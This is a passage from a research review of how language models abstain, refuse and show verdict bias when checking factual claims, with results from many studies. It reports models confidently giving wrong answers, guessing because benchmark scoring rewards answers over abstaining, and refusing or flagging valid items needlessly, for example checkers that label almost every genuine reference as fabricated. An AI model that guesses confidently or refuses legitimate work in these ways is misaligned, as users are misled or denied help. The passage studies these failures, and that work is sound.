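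To find the components that matter in general, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component an adjustable gate that could scale its output down to zero. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. They call a component abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close. Together, these components form the commit-abstain circuit, which makes up about 5% of the components in a typical model.

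In all ten models, components that promote commitment outnumbered those that promote abstention by at least 1.4 to 1 over the first 60% of the layers. The running margin in favor of commitment rose through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up abstaining. In correct abstentions, the margin then dropped sharply. In unsupported commitments, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop that followed was too small to make it negative.

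When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, the model answered more often, not less. Of all replies, 32% changed from abstaining to answering, and only 3% changed the other way. A component counts as commitment-promoting under the gates if it favors answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Removing these components therefore takes away some of the model's ability to tell the two apart, and the AUROC fell by 0.17 on average.

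Amplifying the components that promote abstention by up to threefold reduced unsupported commitments from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised false abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Amplifying the components that promote commitment had almost exactly the reverse effect.

Nguyen and colleagues did better by reading the components separately, without changing them. They trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable, and let the model answer only if the prediction was high enough. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 69.2% using the sign of the margin to 81.4% using the network. False abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. On two benchmarks not used in training, the gain was 6.9 points.

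Some of the 12.2 points probably come from a better threshold, because the researchers tuned the network's threshold on separate questions and left the margin's at zero. The policy also needs the model's internal numbers, which someone running an open model locally can access but a prompt cannot provide.

The gain was largest on KUQ, where the share of correct decisions rose from 71% to 92%. Questions about unsolved problems and future events may be recognizable from their wording, so the network might have detected the style of the question rather than whether the model knew the answer. A network that used the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the sign of the margin, which counts against this explanation. But the comparison methods did not include a classifier that used only the text of the question.

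### Refusals set off by a recent date

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran that comparison on ConfabQA, a new benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions are about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. Others are about obscure facts from before the cutoff or events after it. Without the obscure questions, it would be impossible to tell whether a model was reacting to its own ignorance or to dates.

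Qwen3-1.7B answered as follows.

| Kind of question | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All | 784 | 235 (30.0%) | 147 (18.8%) | 402 (51.3%) |

The model failed 156 questions about older facts without refusing any. For example, it named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft as the US president from 1909 to 1913. If ignorance triggered refusals, the model should have refused some of these questions. All 147 refusals were on questions about recent events, nearly all of which mention a year. The refusals typically began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei concludes that a date cue triggers the refusal, not the model's uncertainty.

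That seems right, but the date alone was not enough to make the model refuse, since it also gave 246 wrong answers to questions about recent events. The data are rough too. Kazei designed most of the recent questions to elicit refusals, and 107 of them are about facts from before the stated cutoff, according to the dataset's dates, some of which are wrong. Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own answers. Gemini with web search, a stricter grader, agreed with 87% of the labels, and by its labels there were 121 refusals.

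Token probabilities don't reliably identify the failures. In Qwen3-1.7B's replies, they averaged about 0.90 for correct answers and about 0.86 for all other replies, with a large overlap. The most confident wrong answers, including the one about Roosevelt, averaged about 0.95.

Kazei then tested whether the model's internal state before the first word contains information that the question does not. For questions the model failed, a probe, a simple classifier trained on that internal state, had to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. Four other classifiers did the same task using only features of the question. One used its words, another used details such as its length and any year it mentioned, and the last two also used its subject and expected difficulty. Only the probe's lead over the best of these four counts as evidence about the model.

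For Qwen3-1.7B, always predicting "wrong" would be correct on 73.2% of the failed questions. The best text classifier reached 82.0% and the probe 89.4%, a lead of 7.4 points. The probe's lead was 9.6 points on questions about recent events, so the internal state contains information about the coming refusal beyond the date. The lead was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

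On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with 82% accuracy, only 2.4 points better than the best of the other classifiers, which used the question's subject, its expected difficulty and details of its text. Without this comparison, a study could have reported the 82% as evidence that the model's internal state indicates whether its answer will be correct. That state clearly indicates whether the model is about to refuse, but contains very little information about whether its answer will be true.

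### Why a cautious opening often ends in an answer

If the first token settles the outcome, forcing a cautious first token should produce a refusal. Kazei tried this with 30 recent-event questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. Forcing "As" as the first token led the model to refuse 11 of them (37%). Forcing "No" led it to refuse 27% and answer two others correctly.

Kazei also derived a "refusal direction" from the probe and added it directly to the model's internal state once, at the end of the prompt. At a suitable strength, 97% of the replies opened with a refusal word, but only 30% ended as refusals. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model originally named Luis Llosa. After the change, its reply began "As of 2024" and gave another wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

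This happens because "As of" can introduce either an admission of ignorance or a dated statement of fact. The intervention acts only on the first token. The model then chooses each later token based on the question and the text so far, and for these questions it already favored an answer. This is consistent with the 97.6% agreement that Nguyen and colleagues found, because when a model opens with "Unfortunately" without being forced to, the opening and the rest of the reply have the same cause. Forcing the opening removes that link. With only 30 questions per condition, the differences between 27%, 30% and 37% mean little.

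Pushing the model away from refusal mostly produced wrong answers. On 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had refused, the strongest push made 77% of the replies wrong, so there was little sign that the refusals had been hiding correct answers. Pushing towards refusal also spoiled some answers that had been correct. At the strength that made 97% of the originally wrong replies open cautiously, only 57% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, and 30% became wrong.

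Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. It refused up to 87% of the questions it had answered wrongly, but only when the push was several times larger than the internal state itself. With smaller pushes it refused 30% to 40%, about the same as Qwen. Kazei did not test whether the same direction is involved in policy refusals.

### What training contributes

A model can abstain in the right places only if its training has given it a reason to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins its explanation with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from similar facts and must have seen them. The fewer times it has seen one, the less likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions,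 the error rate of a model after pretraining alone will be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

The proof rests on a link between producing valid statements and recognizing them. Suppose a question has C possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and abstaining is not an option. Let m be the lowest error rate that any model of a given type could achieve when sorting correct answers from incorrect ones by the probability it assigns them. Then the model's error rate when answering is at least

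2 × (1 − 1/C) × m.

For a fact with no pattern that the model has not learned, m is close to 1/2, the rate of a coin flip. The error rate is then at least 99.7% for a birthday, which has 365 possible answers, and at least 50% for a true-or-false question, which has two. A small model that has stored fewer facts will lack the answer more often, but on a verification question half of its guesses will be correct and look like knowledge.

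Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that has a probability p of being right therefore expects p points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should always answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and one may give partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will, in effect, train them to guess. (A later version of the argument appeared in the journal Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).)

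The incentive to guess is much stronger for verification questions than for open ones. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while a random true-or-false verdict earns half a point. This may partly explain why the commercial models that Davidson and colleagues tested refused some open questions about obscure data but never refused to judge statements about that data.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a random verdict loses one point on average. Terven and colleagues use a score that follows the same rule on a different scale.

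However, a small model does not have to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, points out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence. Recognizing its limits can therefore be easier for a small model. But the small models that Qazi and colleagues tested answered more readily than the larger ones, which suggests that nobody had trained them to use this advantage.

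The argument about scoring is plausible, but it is based on reasoning and a count of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the scoring. It also cannot explain why models differ so much, since developers compete on much the same benchmarks. Kazei compared two model families on PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and other subjects that range from famous to obscure. Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the questions, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7% and Qwen3-4B refused 1.6%. The table gives full results for the two models closest in size, with Llama's calculated from the published counts.

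| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 15% | 84% | 15% |

Both models got about the same number of questions right, but Qwen gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The larger Qwen model refused no more often than the smaller one, so size cannot explain the difference. PopQA does not test recent events, so the date cue that explains Qwen3-1.7B's refusals does not explain Llama's. On ConfabQA, too, Llama refused roughly 25 of the 57 older questions it failed, as well as 475 of the 487 recent ones.

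A likely cause is a stage in Llama's later training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers took snippets from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They then sampled several of the model's answers to each question and scored them to measure its knowledge. They used the results to build training examples that encouraged the model to answer questions it had knowledge about and refuse those it was unsure of. The stated aim was for the model to "know what it knows", rather than to teach it new facts.

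Kazei attributes the difference on PopQA to this stage, and notes that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma do not describe a similar one. The models' internal states are consistent with this explanation. On PopQA, a probe that used these states to predict whether answers were correct beat the best text classifier by 25 points on Llama 3.2 3B and by 4 points on Qwen3-1.7B, and most of Llama's lead remained after Kazei removed the refused questions. So Llama's internal state contains information about whether an answer will be correct, which a model needs in order to refuse the right questions.

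This is still a hypothesis. The Llama report predates the 3B model, which may not have had the same training, and the two families differ in many other ways. Testing it properly would require training the same model with and without the factuality stage. Experiments that train small models to abstain offer more direct evidence on whether such training works.

### From open questions to verdicts

In ConfabQA and PopQA, the model must supply a fact, and the benchmarks used by Nguyen and colleagues also consist mainly of open questions. The percentages may therefore be quite different for verification questions, where the model can always answer "true" or "false". The commit-abstain margin also cannot detect the most common failure on such questions. Because it treats "Yes" and "No" alike, it cannot distinguish a correct verdict from a wrong one or reveal a bias towards one label.

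The answer format causes a further problem. A model that replies "Not enough information" begins with "Not", which is missing from the list of 17 abstention tokens. A model that replies in JSON begins with a bracket whatever its verdict, which it chooses later when it fills in the label. The same kind of competition between scores presumably takes place then, but none of these experiments measured it.

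Llama's factuality training may not carry over to verdicts either. The developers built it from questions that ask for a fact, and it may have taught the models to decline that kind of question in particular. That would fit the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which declined Robertson and colleagues' open questions about three times as often as it declined the claims in Saju and colleagues' study.

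## Bias towards one verdict and the wording of the question

Verdict bias is a tendency to give one label regardless of the claim. A model that answers readily may have this bias, which can easily be mistaken for skill on a test. Always answering "false" would have done about as well as Llama 2 7B in Qazi and colleagues' test, and it would score 100% on a test containing only false claims.

The cause of a bias towards one verdict can be hard to identify. A model that replies "no" to "Is this claim true? Answer yes or no" rejects the claim, picks a particular word and picks the option printed last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tested large models on moral dilemmas, points out that a yes-or-no question merges these three choices into a single token. The model may favor rejection, the word "no" or the last position, and one question is not enough to tell which.

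### Measuring the bias

The simplest check for bias towards one verdict is to use equal numbers of true and false claims and report accuracy on each separately. It works best if every true claim has a false counterpart that takes the same knowledge to judge, such as "Queen formed in London" and "Queen formed in Manchester". Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may only mean that one group is harder.

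Another check is to reverse the question while keeping the claim the same. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of "Is it true that Queen formed in London?" and "Is it false that Queen formed in London?" Over many claims, its shares of "yes" answers for the two wordings should therefore add up to 100%, whether or not the answers are correct. If the shares are 30% and 40%, the model answers "no" 15 percentage points too often on each wording. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) used essentially this calculation to test models on stories in several languages. It found an average bias of 11 points towards "no", but the size depended heavily on the combination of model and language.

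A confusion matrix sets the correct labels against the labels the model gave. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested whether models can tell genuine academic references from fabricated ones. For Qwen3 8B, their published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Model says "fabricated" | Model says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 606 fabricated references | 592 | 14 |
| 513 genuine references | 487 | 26 |

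The model flagged 97.7% of the fabricated references, but also 94.9% of the genuine ones. It flagged 1,079 references in all, and picking that many at random would have caught about 584 fabrications, only eight fewer than the model did. A flag raised the probability that a reference was fabricated from 54.2% to just 54.9%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four cells into one number. Let TP be the fabricated references that the model flagged, FN the fabricated ones it missed, FP the genuine ones it flagged and TN the genuine ones it accepted. Then

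MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect model scores 1, a model that is always wrong scores −1, and a model whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. (If a model gives only one label, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually set the result to 0.) For Qwen3 8B,

MCC = (592 × 26 − 487 × 14) / √(1,079 × 606 × 513 × 40) = 8,574 / 115,834 ≈ 0.074.

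F1, a more common measure, would have hidden the problem. It combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Qwen3 8B's F1 score was 0.703, the same as it would have been if the model had flagged every reference.

### Checkers that flag nearly everything

The genuine references in this test are mostly machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the fabricated references by altering genuine ones, for example by swapping the author lists of two papers, and had language models invent others. The models being tested had to judge the references from memory, without a search tool.

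| Model | Fabricated references flagged | Genuine references flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97.5% | 94.0% | 0.090 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 94.9% | 0.074 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 0.047 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 0.358 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.755 |

Increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters did not help. The 4B model flagged 95.9% of all references as fabricated, and the 14B model flagged 98.5%. The prompt allowed the answer "uncertain", but the four models hardly used it, and the median confidence in each model's answers was 0.95. These are clear hallucinations, since the models confidently labelled hundreds of real papers as fabricated.

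In practice the result would be even worse, because most references are genuine. If 2% were fabricated, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, Qwen3 8B would flag about 20 fabricated references and 930 genuine ones out of 1,000. A person would have to check about 950 references to find those 20, which is hardly better than checking them all.

The prompt's wording may partly explain this bias. It defined 14 ways a reference can be wrong but gave no comparable description of a genuine one. Kim and colleagues tried other wordings on 150 references, but only with four larger models. Removing the list of errors lowered GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58% to 42%, and a much shorter prompt lowered it to 21%. The shorter prompt also cut the detection rate from 91% to 72%, so part of the change came from the model labelling more references genuine, whether or not they were.

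A program also searched for a better prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper commercial model of undisclosed size. On references the program had not seen, false alarms on genuine references fell from 47% to 22%, and detection of fabricated ones fell from 87% to 75%. The average of the accuracies on fabricated and genuine references rose from 70% to 76%, so the new prompt did more than make the model call fewer references fabricated. Whether a similar search would help Qwen3 8B is unknown.

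### Do models prefer "no"?

Earlier work had suggested that language models lean towards rejection in general. In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) took yes-or-no questions with a supporting text and turned each into a true statement and a false one. For example, ChatGPT called both "The answer to the question is 'Yes'" and "The answer to the question is 'No'" false when the question was whether quartz could be useful if plants died off and there was no oxygen.

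In replies that gave a verdict, Mistral 7B rejected 57% of the true statements and accepted 27% of the false ones. GPT-4 showed a smaller bias in the same direction, with rates of 26% and 18%. Each true statement was paired with a false one that required the same knowledge, so ignorance alone cannot explain the gap between the two error rates.

Song and colleagues report that having the model rewrite the text and the statement first reduces the problem. This is doubtful for Mistral 7B, which declined more often after rewriting but did not judge better. Wrong rejections of true statements fell from 1,052 to 876, but replies without a verdict rose from 429 to 792. Among the remaining verdicts, the share of wrong rejections rose slightly, from 57% to 59%.

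*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested whether models were rejecting the content of a claim or just preferred to write "No". Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o were given each question in two forms. One form asked for "Yes" or "No", and the other offered two answers, so that a model could reject a claim without writing "No". The lean towards rejection was consistently smaller in the second form, which suggests that a preference for the word "No" contributed to it.

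They also sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had it wrong or lacked the relevant knowledge. The preference for "No" was strongest when the model lacked the knowledge. So when a small model answers "No" from memory, it may mean little more than that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Something similar might explain the Qwen3 results, since a small model will not have memorized most machine-learning papers, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

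Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, started from the opposite expectation. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and models trained on human text might do the same. Braun put 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish to five models, in five wordings each. Llama 3.1 8B, the only small one, gave these answers to the 3,394 English questions (the accuracies are calculated from Braun's results for each task):

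| Wording | For the first option | For the second option | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What kind of clause is this?" (two options) | 2,915 | 479 | 61% |
| "Is this clause valid?" | 2,003 ("yes") | 1,391 ("no") | 73% |
| "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | 2,279 ("yes") | 1,115 ("no") | 74% |
| "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" | 2,532 ("yes") | 862 ("no") | 71% |
| "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | 1,390 ("no") | 2,004 ("yes") | unclear |

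The data for Llama 3.1 8B do not really support Braun's conclusion that, in English, the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Braun bases this on the rise from 479 choices of the second option under the supposedly neutral wording to 1,391 answers of "no" under the yes-or-no wording. But Braun always listed the option that matches "yes" first, and under the neutral wording Llama chose it 86% of the time, although it was correct for only about half the questions. On one task, whether a contract clause caps liability, Llama chose "Cap" 1,241 times out of 1,246. The neutral wording produced the most lopsided answers of the first four wordings. The yes-or-no wording corrected some of that, but Llama still said "yes" too often, with 627 wrong "yes" answers and 303 wrong "no" answers.

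The "disagree" wording is Braun's most surprising evidence, because "no" again outnumbers the 479. But here "no" stands for the first option, so the fair comparison is with 2,915, and the number has fallen by half. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions about each text, or 50% of the time overall. Llama said "no" 37% of the time. (Braun's results for the separate tasks seem to treat the 2,004 answers as "no" instead of "yes". That would raise the figure to 46%, which is still not a bias towards "no".)

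Three of the larger models do fit Braun's description better. Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o said "yes" to only 37% to 38% of the plain English yes-or-no questions. Gemma 2 27B said "yes" to 71%. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

### The direction depends on the model

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compares 29 models on short logical questions. In a typical one, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked, "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" Because the questions need no stored knowledge, they make a preference for one answer easier to see, though they don't involve factual claims about the world. The table gives accuracy for some of the small models, averaged over the question types that share a correct answer.

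| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 29% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 61% | 74% |

The direction of the bias switches back and forth even within the Qwen3 family. The researchers restricted the 4B model to "Yes" or "No" because it otherwise often ignored the format, but they let the others reply freely. Mistral 7B leans towards "yes" here, although it leaned towards "false" when Song and colleagues gave it supporting texts. The versions may differ, but a bias measured on one task is a poor guide to the bias on another.

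Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of its two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models did better than guessing, and the only small models among them are Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B. Llama 3.1 8B has almost no skill despite having almost no bias, so removing a bias is not enough to make a model useful.

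### Frequent labels

With more than two labels, a model can also default to the most common one. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) used claims in 25 languages with seven labels, including "mostly true" and "partly true/misleading". In the training data, 39% of the claims were labelled "false" and 23% "partly true/misleading".

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B with XLM-R, which has only 270 million parameters. They trained XLM-R to output one of the seven labels, and it cannot write a justification. Their main measure, macro-F1, scores each label separately and averages the seven scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. XLM-R scored 57.7%, while the best of the larger models, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that the researchers had trained further, scored 16.9%.

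Accuracy makes the larger models look better than macro-F1 does. When trained with evidence, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 39.5% on accuracy but only 15.9% on macro-F1. If the test claims have the same mix of labels as the training claims, always answering "false" would score about 39% on accuracy and about 8% on macro-F1. Shcharbakova and colleagues infer from such gaps that the larger models favor frequent labels. That is likely, but they publish no confusion matrix, and they acknowledge that errors in reading the models' replies could have contributed. They also report only macro-F1 for XLM-R, so it is unclear whether it had less of this bias or was better at the task.

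The researchers also trained the models differently, adjusting all of XLM-R's parameters but only a small added set in the larger models. However, XLM-R scored 51.4% even when they trained only its final layer, so the training method probably does not explain most of the gap. Someone with thousands of labeled claims and no need for written reasons may do better with a small classifier than with any prompt.

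The favored label can also be "not enough information". *DeepSciVerify* (2026) gave large models scientific claims along with abstracts, and GPT-5.4 used that label for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite tendency. A balanced test with three labels therefore needs claims of all three kinds.

### Asking in both polarities

For a single claim, the obvious precaution is to ask the question both ways and accept the verdict only if the two answers are consistent. Song and colleagues' figures for Mistral 7B give a rough estimate of the effect if we assume that the model's errors on a true statement and its false counterpart are independent, which they probably are not.

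| Result for the pair | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the true one, rejects the false one | 0.43 × 0.73 | 31% |
| Rejects the true one, accepts the false one | 0.57 × 0.27 | 15% |
| Rejects both | 0.57 × 0.73 | 42% |
| Accepts both | 0.43 × 0.27 | 12% |

Treating the contradictory pairs as abstentions would give the user a verdict on 47% of claims (coverage), and about 67% of those verdicts would be correct (selective accuracy), compared with 58% of single verdicts. Researchers have used paired questions on small models mainly to measure bias, and none of the studies discussed here reports how accurate verdicts from such pairs are on real claims.

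Accuracy on reversed questions depends heavily on how they express the negation. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid". Although the meaning is the same, Gemma 4 12B's accuracy fell from 78% to 14% with the "not" versions, as its share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 76%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 51% to 36%. A likely reason is that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Is it false that...?" was the safest reversal they tried, but its average accuracy was still only 58%, compared with 71% for "Is it true that...?" Some contradictions between paired answers will therefore come from the negation rather than from doubt about the claim.

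### Balancing the options

A prompt can avoid "yes" and "no" by offering two full statements, such as "Queen formed in London" and "Queen did not form in London", and asking which is correct. Song and colleagues tested this kind of format on three small models and found that it reduced the lean towards rejection and improved accuracy, measured by a weighted F1 score. But in Braun's test, Llama 3.1 8B did worse with two statements than with "yes" or "no". Braun never reversed the order of the statements, so the model may have been favoring whichever came first, or the wording of one of them. Asking twice, with the order swapped, would reveal a bias towards one position.

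The answer words can matter even when the options are balanced. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.479, about as well as guessing, when "No" meant "correct", but 0.754 when "0" meant "correct". Qwen 2.5 14B was much less sensitive, scoring 0.802 with "No" and 0.838 with "0". An arbitrary symbol may therefore be safer than a word whose usual meaning conflicts with its role in the prompt.

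### Correcting for the baseline preference

Someone running a model locally can often read the probability it assigns to each label, and can use these probabilities to estimate and remove the model's bias towards one verdict. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in computer systems, describes two such methods. Contextual calibration replaces the claim with text with no content, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities. Batch calibration averages the probabilities over many unlabeled claims.

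Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.3 and "false" 0.7 when the claim is "N/A". For a real claim, it gives 0.4 and 0.6, so its uncorrected verdict is "false". Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "true" and 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "false". The corrected verdict is "true" because the real claim made "true" more likely than it was with "N/A".

Batch calibration is risky in fact-checking when most of the claims in a batch are false, because a good model will often answer "false" and the correction will treat some of that as bias. A batch with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims avoids this, but someone must already have checked the claims to assemble it.

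Both methods only move the point at which a model switches labels, so they help only if the model's probabilities differ between true and false claims. The confidence a model states in its reply is usually too coarse for this purpose. Kim and colleagues found that, for seven of eight larger models, choosing the best possible threshold on stated confidence improved F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points. They did not examine the small Qwen3 models' token probabilities, which might contain more information.

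Hasan and colleagues note that researchers established these corrections on models from 2021 to 2024, and suggest that the corrections would often work on current models. None of the studies discussed here tests them on small models judging factual claims, so anyone who uses them should first measure accuracy separately on true and false claims, with and without the correction.

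## Instructions, label definitions and answer format

Users who cannot read a model's probabilities can still try to change its verdicts by rewriting the instructions. An instruction may only move the threshold for answering, which reduces errors but increases abstentions, or the reverse. Or it may improve discrimination, the model's ability to tell true, false and undecidable claims apart, which can reduce both. A study has to report both errors and abstentions to show which effect an instruction had, and many studies of prompts report only one.

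### Permission to abstain

The simplest way to let a model abstain is to offer a third label. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of three commercial models on 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that was either true or false. The models answered once with only those two labels and once with "Unknown" added. The table gives averages.

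| Labels offered | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 79.4% | 20.6% | not offered |
| True, false, unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |

The extra label reduced the number of correct verdicts by about 20 per 100 problems and the number of wrong ones by about 15. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, the label is worth offering only when a wrong verdict does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

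Ling and colleagues argue that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. When they replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. Without the option, the models solved about 66% of the problems they had previously declined.

But the models used the third label somewhat selectively, even though it made them much more willing to decline. The 66% is well below the 79% of problems they solved overall, and 91% of the verdicts they still gave when "Unknown" was available were correct. That share would have stayed at 79% if they had declined problems at random. One model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so it seems to have been unsure and to have used the only label that fitted.

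The effect almost disappeared on four-option questions, mostly about science, medicine and general knowledge, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. Relabelling the answers to the logic problems as A, B and C changed little, so the letters don't explain the difference. A third label may matter more when the model is given evidence, because checking a claim against evidence is more like the logic problems, and closed-book checking is more like the general-knowledge questions.

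In the Gemma 4 family, the smaller instruction-tuned versions, E2B and E4B (about 2 and 4 billion effective parameters), chose "Unknown" more often than the 26B and 31B versions. But in the fact-checking comparisons by Saju and colleagues and by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger model of a family declined more often. Whether smaller or larger models decline more often therefore depends on the task.

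A model may also ignore the option to answer "not enough information". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models with this option still gave a definite verdict on about 90% of claims, and often did so when the search had failed to find the relevant article. Their accuracy stayed high because failed searches were rare.

### Telling the model when to abstain

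An explicit instruction to abstain has a stronger effect than a label. For *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) wrote 50 questions, 10 of which could be answered from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, and some of the prompts also demanded a confident answer. Without an abstention instruction, GPT-4o mini answered all 10 answerable questions correctly but also answered 19 of the other 40. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it declined all 40, but also one of the 10 answerable ones. GPT-4o made the same single false abstention.

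This is more than a shift in threshold, because a model that declined 41 of the 50 questions at random would have declined about eight of the ten answerable ones. However, Hintsanen designed the questions to fall into clearly distinct categories, and ten answerable questions are too few to estimate false abstention reliably.

A second test used 100 questions with no supplied text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all of them, as instructed, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62. Because abstaining was always correct, the test measures whether a model follows the instruction, not whether it can tell when to abstain. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of these models, so the gap is only indirect evidence about small models.

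Small models do not always follow instructions as intended. When Qazi and colleagues told small models to give a verdict only if absolutely certain, the models answered more claims, although the same prompt also changed the answer format and often the language. However, *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that a carefully written system prompt can increase abstention, and that going from Llama 3.1 8B to the 405B version made almost no difference on average to how well the models abstained. Small models may be no worse than large ones at recognizing unanswerable questions, but less responsive to instructions to decline them.

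An instruction can also fail because of its wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes telling models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. This worked for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. An instruction that fails on a small model may therefore need rewording, and testing only one wording cannot show that the model is unable to follow it.

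### Two opposite rules for missing evidence

Label definitions matter most when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Two recent systems give the model opposite rules for this case.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a fact-checking program built around Qwen3 4B. The model writes search queries, summarizes the articles a search engine returns, combines the summaries and chooses one of four verdicts. Under its instructions, the model should answer "refuted", not "not enough evidence", if no credible source supports a claim. It should use "not enough evidence" only as a last resort, when a thorough search has found nothing relevant or the claim is too vague to judge.

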